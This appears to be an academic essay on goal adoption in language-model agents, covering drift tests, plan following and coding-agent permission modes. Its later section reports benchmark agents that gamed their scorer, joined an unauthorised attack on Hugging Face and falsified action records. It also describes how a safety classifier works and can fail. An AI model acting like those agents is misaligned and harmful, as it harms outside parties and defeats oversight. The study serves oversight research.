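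Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that matching internal representations or circuits with everyday categories such as belief, desire and intention is too fragile a method to answer the questions researchers care about. Williams's comparison illustrates the difficulty. The representation of "rabbit" is very like an intention if the list of marks omits commitment, but on Bratman's account it lacks a central feature. More detailed measurements of "rabbit" would not settle which list to use. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, similarly trace disputes about these models to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

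Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. For adopted goals, neither seems sufficient alone. Intentions differ from desires in their role, so researchers can identify an internal state as an intention only by finding out how it affects later reasoning and action. Interventions on internal states already depend on behaviour, because their result is a change in what the network does. Behaviour is also much better evidence when researchers can change one internal state while keeping the agent's surroundings the same.

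The Sokoban studies come closest to combining the two. Researchers can read the network's plan and change it, which changes where the boxes go. In gpt-oss-20b, they can read a good deal about the grid and the next move, but changing what they read has had little effect on the model's choice. When Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from altered grids, the agent's choices changed only if they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the description of the grid or just before the move. Replacing the description's activations in every layer is much like giving the model another grid, so this does not isolate a state that marks the goal as adopted.

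## Tests of language-model agents with plans and changing goals

An adopted goal may be hard to find in a language model's activations, but researchers can also write one into its input text. They can then offer the agent an attractive alternative to the goal, give it a plan, or change the request halfway through, and watch what it does. Most of the models in these tests now have stronger successors, so the comparisons between conditions matter more than the scores.

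### Keeping a goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with a simulated fund manager. The prompt gave the agent a goal, such as maximising profits, and the agent bought and sold shares each quarter. It also received news and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, but did not directly tell it to change its goal. The drift score is the fall in the proportion of its budget that the agent invested in line with its original goal, compared with a run without this pressure. An agent that invested 90 percent of its budget that way without pressure and 60 percent under pressure would score 0.3.

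All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. With profit as the goal, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. They drifted much less when the prompt called profit their "one and only goal" and told them to ignore emissions completely. The stronger wording works rather like Bratman's filter, since it rules out a consideration instead of giving the goal more weight, but it also makes the instruction clearer. A human manager told simply to maximise profits might reasonably treat an email from a major investor as news about what the fund wants. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no agreed criterion for goal drift and that it is hard to distinguish from acceptable adaptation.

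Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with newer models and a more explicit prompt. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then started the newer models partway through a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. The prompt still stated the original goal, but Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from it, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

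Steady behaviour in the first test is therefore weak evidence of commitment, because an agent that has served its goal for ten quarters can keep serving it just by repeating itself. Arike and colleagues had already found signs of such repetition. The more of an agent's earlier replies they replaced with random sentences, the more it drifted. An equally long stretch of filler text usually had much less effect, so the length of the run alone does not explain the drift. They consider this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

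### Which record the agent follows

A written goal can serve as a record of adoption only if the agent acts on it, and the main difficulty in interpreting these tests is telling whether the agent does. Behaviour that matches the written goal may instead come from the agent's past actions, which are also in the text it reads, or from habits it learned in training.

Menon and colleagues separated the effect of the written goal from that of past actions by editing the goal. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they changed the goal in its original prompt to minimising emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually adopted it.

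The models that switched were evidently following the written goal. The other two seem to have given more weight to the record of past actions, though the news and emails after the edit also favoured profit and may have contributed. But switching immediately does not show that a model has commitments of its own, because an agent that reread its instructions before every step and did whatever they required would pass this test perfectly. Such an agent would have an explicit representation of its goal in the text, but the goal would be stable only as long as nobody edited the text.

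An agent can also identify its goal but fail to act on it fully. In another test, agents had to minimise emissions until they reached a threshold and then maximise profits. GPT-4o-mini played the first phase and ten further steps before other models took over. Most of these models recognised that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the low-emission shares bought for the old goal, even though the prompt explicitly required them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings.

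Asking an agent what its goal is provides some information, because Arike and colleagues found that models that drifted more were more likely to state a different goal at the end of the run. But the agent answers after reading its own trades, and it could infer a goal from them as an observer would.

### Following a written plan

*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program in which a language model fixes faults in software, using four models and eight variations of the plan. A standard plan helped the agents fix more faults than they did with no plan, but a poor plan was worse than none. Periodic reminders reduced violations of the plan and improved success.

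The harm from poor plans is good evidence that a written plan affects what agents do, but it is harder to show that an agent is following a good plan. Hirzel and Jabbarvand found that agents without a plan fell back on workflows they had learned in training. If a plan ends with running the tests and the agent runs them, it may have done so because of the plan or because it always does. Testing an agent with an unusual plan, or one that leaves out a habitual step, would distinguish the two.

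An agent can depart from its plan without failing. If a travel site has already filled in the dates, for example, the agent doesn't need to carry out the step "enter the dates". *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) therefore measures adherence as the share of still-needed steps that the agent completes before it runs out of actions. If one step of a six-step plan becomes unnecessary and the agent completes four of the other five, it scores 80 percent. This measure fits the planning theory better than one that counts every omission, because a planner can change the means while keeping the end.

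The success rates do not show why reminders help. A reminder might restore a commitment that the agent had lost, as a note on the handlebars would help Bratman's forgetful cyclist. Or the plan may only ever have been one piece of text among many, which influences the agent more when it is recent.

### When the user changes the request

People also expect an agent to abandon a goal when they change their request. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models during 165 tasks on test websites, usually 60 percent of the way through. Each interruption added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail.

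In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey started at a place called Randyland. In a successful run, the agent changed the starting point and recalculated the route before answering. It could fail by acknowledging the message but leaving the old starting point in the route planner, so that it reported times for the wrong journey.

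Thirty actions after users added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 55 percent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 44 percent, and the three non-Claude models had completed between 23 and 30 percent. After corrections, Opus had completed more than 50 percent of the tasks within about 15 actions, whereas most models almost never succeeded in runs without the correction, so the agents were using what users told them. After an interruption, they typically took about as many actions as before but wrote more text, which suggests that interruptions mainly led to more deliberation.

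These figures do not measure how much harm the interruptions did, because Zou and colleagues compared interrupted runs with runs that never received the new information. An agent may have failed because the task was too hard even with a complete request. Tasks that a model completed without the added requirement are more informative. Opus failed only one of its 22 such tasks when it received the update, but Mistral Large 3 failed five of 14. When the researchers spread necessary information over several messages, success generally rose with each message, as one would expect, because each one supplied something the agent needed.

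### What to salvage

An agent that revises its plan by starting again wastes work that is still useful. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding what to salvage. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, narrowed the results to one area, and then kept only the hotels with high ratings. Each step used the result of the previous one.

| The user's message | What the agent keeps | What it changes |
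|---|---|---|
| Also check the reviews | All three results | Adds a step for the reviews |
| Never mind the fancy options | The search and the area filter | Drops the rating filter and adjusts the next step, ranking, to the longer list |
| I'd rather be near the airport | The search | Redoes the area filter and everything after it |

To apply the rule, the agent must record which parts of the request each result depended on. It keeps a result only if nothing the result depended on, directly or through earlier results, has changed. If an affected result can be made valid again with little work, the agent repairs it. Otherwise, the agent discards the result and works it out again.

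The airport case is the hardest. The list of highly rated hotels is outdated because all the hotels on it are in the wrong area, even though the user has said nothing about ratings. If the agent had applied the rating filter to the whole city first, the list would still be valid. The rating requirement is the same in both cases, but the agent should redo the list in the first and keep it in the second. Chowdhury proves that any fixed rule based only on a step's own requirement will sometimes reuse outdated results or redo valid ones.

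Chowdhury therefore has the language model identify only what kind of change the user has made. Ordinary code then traces the consequences through the plan. On 1,080 simulated changes to travel tasks, a version of the rule with no language model had an average cost of 67.95, 43 percent less than the 119.15 for restarting. GPT-4o achieved 44 percent of the possible savings when it judged each result separately. When it classified the change once, it achieved all of them for standard messages and about 90 percent for paraphrased ones.

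On a set of artificial plans, the separate judgements achieved 28 percent of the savings and reused 30 outdated results, while the single classification achieved all the savings and reused no outdated results. In a third environment, however, GPT-4o's separate judgements achieved 98.5 percent of the savings, with one serious error in 150 cases.

This is a measured benefit of recording how the parts of a plan depend on each other. It depends on the record being complete and on the agent being able to undo its actions. An agent that has already paid for a nonrefundable room cannot get the money back by discarding the result. The rule applies only after the user has changed the request, so in Cariani's terms it guides revision rather than reconsideration.

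### A plan or just more thinking

Writing a plan also gives an agent extra reasoning and a text to reread, and either could explain an improvement. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison. The researchers gave agents ordinary-English descriptions of tasks such as stacking blocks and assigning hospital beds, and checked every action against a formal model that the agents could not see. They chose older language models without built-in training for long reasoning. The table shows the percentage of 40 solvable tasks for which each language model produced a correct plan.

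| Model | Straight to the plan | Free-form reasoning first | List of subgoals first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |

Listing subgoals helped the two stronger models about as much as free-form reasoning did, and it helped GPT-4o-mini less. These figures show no sign that subgoals add anything beyond the extra thinking, though none of the gains remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Listing subgoals took about a third fewer tokens, so it may still be a more efficient way to get the benefit.

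The same models did worse when they acted through tools one step at a time. GPT-4o's best result fell from 77.5 to 40 percent, although the model could have made a full plan before acting. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3 percent of their actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan, and liken them to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test an agent that had to write a full plan before acting.

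They also gave the models ten impossible tasks, such as moving balls with a robot whose grippers cannot pick anything up. The models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. Even Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent would carry on if it never noticed that its goal was impossible, so the result is clearer evidence of poor judgement about what is possible than of excessive commitment.

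Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tested an external goal store. A language model proposes goals and actions for playing a video game, while ordinary code keeps the adopted plan and presents it to the part of the system that acts. The agent never abandoned its plan when the store was on, but switching the store off raised the abandonment score from 0 to 1, the maximum.

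The contrast is weaker than it looks because of how Arjmandi counted abandoned plans. With the store off, the code still compiled a plan in the background, and Arjmandi counted the agent as abandoning it when its actions did not match. The agent never saw this plan, so the mismatches do not show that it abandoned one. The comparison also covers only one game, with usable scores from only two runs without the store. No agent completed a level in any of the wider project's 52 runs. The comparison shows that the stored plan guided the agent's actions, but not that having the plan made the agent more successful.

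Chowdhury reports a more promising comparison, in which GPT-5 continued a task after its goals had changed. With the full message history, GPT-5 succeeded 11 percent of the time, no better than when it started over. With a short account of what was done and what remained in place of the history, it succeeded 52 percent of the time. Extra memory cannot explain this improvement, because the agent had less to read. But replacing the history removed distracting messages as well as adding a record of the current goals, and the model no longer had to work out what remained.

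Researchers could isolate the effect of adoption by giving two agents the same possible goals in almost the same wording, but marking one goal as adopted for only one of the agents. They could then make a rival goal slightly better and see whether the marking keeps that agent from considering the rival. None of these experiments makes that comparison.

### Adding beliefs, desires and intentions to a language model

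Some researchers build the distinction between desires and intentions into the program around the model. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) survey such systems and sort them by which part of the BDI design machine learning handles. They worry about "eliminativism", the tendency of developers to treat categories like desire and intention as unnecessary once a learned model performs well. They argue that this weakens the engineering of intelligent systems. Their argument is about good design, so a high benchmark score would not refute it, and it does not show that BDI agents perform better.

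Researchers have measured the performance of a few hybrids. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes an earlier system, NatBDI, which falls back on a learned policy when none of its plans applies. Adding just 13 hand-written plans substantially improved its performance on simulated science tasks. But those plans told the agent how to do the tasks, so the improvement may have come from the knowledge in them rather than from any process of adoption.

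Lawton and colleagues' own agent writes its plans while it runs. One question was how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace. The agent turns such a question into a desire, then into an intention with a test for success, and finds or writes a plan to fulfil it. It might look up the runner's pace and the distance, divide one by the other, and round the result. After each step, a separate check determines whether the agent has obtained the information the step was supposed to supply.

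With the small model Qwen3-8B, the agent answered 9.4 percent of 53 benchmark questions correctly in a single attempt. With up to three attempts and feedback on wrong answers, it reached 13.2 percent. Lawton and colleagues attribute the low scores mostly to unreliable web searches and poor use of tools. They did not run the same model without the BDI loop, so the scores do not show whether the loop helped. They compared agents with and without a library of 52 plans from earlier runs, and both scored 9.4 percent. On the Moon question, the agent without the library looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace. The agent with the library got 16.95 and was marked wrong only because it had not rounded to 17.

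The agent keeps an explicit record of its current intention, but this record does only part of what Bratman expects of an intention. The agent turns the desire it extracts from a question into an intention without weighing it against competing desires. In the Moon example, the test for success requires only that a final answer "is known", so the agent could count its goal as achieved with the answer based on the speed of light. A policy layer that would check that an intention is consistent before the agent commits to it is still future work.

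*Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) draws on Bratman and on Cohen and Levesque to design chatbots that can start conversations. If a user mentions an interview tomorrow, the chatbot might plan to send a good-luck message in the morning. If the user later says the interview is off, the chatbot should drop the message. Yang proposes a queue of future messages and lets the system postpone, replace or cancel any of them individually. The design also requires the system to reconsider each message before sending it.

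The queue clearly records what the chatbot has decided to do, but does little to keep it from reconsidering those decisions. This works for a good-luck message, which is easy to reconsider and which nobody is relying on. It would work less well for a promised reminder to take medicine, because the user may have stopped keeping track of the time herself.

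## Deployed agents and the case for an explicit adoption step

Many coding agents can separate proposing a plan from carrying it out. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can switch on plan mode, in which the agent reads files and writes a plan while the program around it blocks edits. The user can then approve the plan, rewrite parts of it or tell the agent to keep planning, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The data company Snowflake offers a similar choice. Its *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a plan mode in which the agent can read but not change anything, and an agent mode in which it starts work as soon as it receives a task.

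### What approval records

When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the program changes the permission mode, a setting that determines which actions need the user's permission. Approval resembles goal adoption, because the agent treats the plan as a proposal beforehand and acts on it afterwards, but the setting records permission to act without recording the goal. Suppose a user approves a plan to repair a login page and chooses auto mode. If the agent also rewrites the payment page in the same folder, the edit normally goes through, because the program checks where the file is and not whether the plan mentions it. The plan presumably still guides the model, but only as text.

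Even plan mode's block on edits depends on how the session started. If the user has made it possible to bypass permissions, the program still instructs the agent to plan without editing, but any edit the agent attempts will run.

OpenAI's *Initial planning tool (#1753)* gave its coding agent, Codex, a tool for keeping a step-by-step task list, which shows progress to the user and helps the model follow its own progress. Vaughan (2026), in *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In*, explains that Codex repeats its planning guidance when the model continues a goal and when the program replaces older messages with a summary. This helps the plan survive the loss of the conversation that produced it. It also caused trouble when developers connected Codex to other planning software, because two planners were then directing the same model. The tool is now optional.

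Codex also has a plan mode, in which OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)* asks the model to discuss the plan with the user and make it detailed enough to hand over. Another code change made the program save the finished proposal as a separate item so that it could replay the session later. That item is easy to find, but it only marks the plan as proposed and doesn't record whether it was adopted.

Some of the clearest commitments in Claude Code are restrictions. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews many of the agent's actions. If the user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not send its changes to the shared copy of the code, the classifier blocks pushes until she lifts the restriction. As with Bratman's filter, the agent's reasons for pushing don't matter. But the program keeps the restriction only in the conversation, which the classifier rereads at each check,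 so the restriction can be lost when the program shortens the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a stored rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

Claude Code comes closest to checking the adoption of a goal when the main agent delegates work to a helper, because the classifier evaluates the task description before the helper starts. The classifier also reviews the helper's actions during the work and its full history at the end.

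### How agents took up an aim nobody assigned

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit a specified weakness in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two staff of the AI evaluation organisation and a colleague from Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

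Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed each agent to use only the specified weakness, and many acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to complete as intended. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and came to hope that Hugging Face's systems held information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI gave the agents only their first aim, and each later aim was a means to an earlier one.

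METR had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
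| Resetting the software they were meant to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents' written reasoning was valuable because the same intrusion could have served different aims. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published before METR's report, described the agents as trying to steal solutions to the benchmark. After reading the reasoning, METR concluded that most were mainly trying to understand the scorer.

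The reasoning also suggests that the agents adopted the aim with little deliberation. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent soon joined it. They often picked a part of the work without asking whether it would help with their own task. One agent that did consider the objection wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

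Once agents had joined, their behaviour showed several marks of planning. They divided the work among particular owners and used words such as "hold" and "veto" to stop each other from acting. One agent promised to run an experiment for the group, though doing so would probably make the agent fail its own task, and then tried to delay. When another agent pressed it to keep its promise, it reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go". METR could not confirm that it went ahead, but the reasoning is still a striking example of commitment to an unauthorised aim, which the system's designers had apparently not asked for.

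### What the records leave open

METR relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and warns that the agents were often unreliable. The investigators did not have time to check the table's classifications carefully. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained actions that agents had falsified, although all the cases METR found were small tests.

A more basic problem is that an agent's written reasons may not be what caused it to act. In the grid experiments by Okcu and colleagues, the model's preference had usually stopped changing well before it wrote a conclusion. Investigators could test whether interest in the scorer caused agents to join by telling the same model how the scorer worked and running it again. METR could not try this because it had no access to the main model.

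The investigation also did not cover how the agents' tendencies arose in training. One researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. If so, some agents' aim may have come more from a habit of collaborating than from reasoning about the scorer.

Developers differ in how much they rely on an agent's own account of what it is doing. METR reports that OpenAI tries to avoid training on a model's written reasoning, which should give the model less incentive to disguise it. The Hugging Face agents worked hard to falsify records of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, which is some evidence that the reasoning was candid, at least about their plans to cheat. Anthropic relies less on the agent's word. If a user tells Claude Code to wait for her review before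 deploying, the restriction stays in place even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. Anthropic's list of what the classifier sees includes the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning.

### Proposals for an adoption filter

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, proposes that a language model should suggest goals and plans while separate software selects which to adopt. An "adoption filter" would turn a candidate goal into an intention only after it met a condition such as passing a feasibility check or getting a person's approval. An "execution monitor" would check whether circumstances still support the intention, and a reconsideration policy would specify what triggers reconsideration, such as new evidence or a risk above some limit.

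Nowaczyk illustrates the design with a fleet of electric vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, the model might suggest that fast charging in hot weather has damaged the battery, and propose running a simulation and then limiting the vehicle's power. Software checks the explanation against known faults and runs the simulation. It imposes the limit only if the predicted risk is high enough and the limit is reversible. If any check fails, the software leaves the vehicle alone and alerts a person.

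Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, addresses a later step, deciding which adopted goal to act on now, which adoption alone does not settle. For example, an assistant with standing commitments to watch its user's work, family messages and health may receive news about all three within minutes. Ferreira proposes an "activation gate" that determines whether the assistant should act, ask, wait or stay silent, based on the situation and the assistant's commitments and authority. That authority comes from a mandate, which the person it serves can revoke. On this view, the Hugging Face agents could not authorise anything by messaging each other, however many of them agreed.

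Neither proposal comes with evidence that it works. Nowaczyk offers design guidance, and Ferreira states that the paper has no empirical results. Researchers have tested related mechanisms, such as Chowdhury's rule for salvaging a plan, but that rule applies only after a user has changed the request. Anthropic has tested its classifier, which mostly reviews actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, internal and outside research suggests that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles permission prompts. This is Anthropic's own summary, and it compares the classifier with distracted people rather than with a filter on goals.

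Auto mode also contains a simple trigger for reconsideration. If the classifier blocks the agent three times in a row, or 20 times in total, the program goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, the program refuses the blocked action but lets the agent keep working. The trigger responds to repeated blocks, so it could miss an agent that pursues the wrong goal without being blocked.

### What an explicit step would add

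If OpenAI's agents had been unable to act on "get into Hugging Face's systems" without first registering it as a goal, software could have checked it once, before hundreds of agents broke it into smaller jobs that looked harmless on their own. Checking whether the agents had authority to pursue the goal would have been easy, since they often recognised that the attack was out of scope. A feasibility check might also have helped. The agents wanted to fool a scorer that they thought would read their transcripts, but as METR understands it, OpenAI was not using one. The plan made sense given what the agents believed, so only a check with access to the real scoring method could have caught the mistake.

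Asking the agents to make these checks themselves would probably have achieved little, because many had already answered the question about authority and carried on. Who can refuse matters more. One agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Pausing for consent can therefore change what an agent does. But these agents also approved each other's parts of the attack, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

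A register of adopted goals would also make investigation easier. METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 in computing credits, mostly on using AI agents to search for what the agents under investigation were trying to do and why. With a register, investigators could at least have started from a list of when each agent adopted a goal and at whose request.

A register would give an overseer something more specific to correct than a long conversation. She could delete the goal and have the program stop everything that depended on it, but this would not always be enough. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which then organised hundreds of other agents. Deleting the goal from the first agent's register would have left the notes in place, and the second agent could have adopted the goal from them.

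The main objection is that the declared goal may not be the one that guides the agent. Throughout the attack, each agent's instructions still contained its original task, which was a poor guide to what the agent was doing. Agents that knowingly went beyond their task might not have registered the new aim. A register therefore protects against this only if the program refuses actions that no registered goal covers. The register would then be useful even if the agent had no commitment to the goals in it, because the overseer's software would be using it. Bratman's argument for adopted goals instead concerns how they help the agent's own reasoning.

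Such a program would be more rigid than today's coding agents. If repairing the login page required a change to the payment page, the agent would have to stop and register a new goal, or the user would have to approve broader goals at the start. Broader goals would cause fewer interruptions but rule out fewer actions. For example, an agent with the goal "improve the website" could justify almost any edit.

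Checks also take time and money. Each call to Claude Code's classifier sends part of the conversation to another model and delays the action, which is one reason to exempt ordinary edits. Vaughan (2026), in *Planning Mode in Practice*, calls plan mode invaluable for ambiguous problems but wasteful for a single-file fix. A designer could require the adoption step only for goals that reach outside the assigned workspace or are hard to undo. That requirement would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face but not to the login page.

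People may also stop reading what they approve. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Approving goals instead of individual actions would mean fewer requests, so people might read them more carefully. If they did not, the register would fill with goals marked as approved that nobody had considered.
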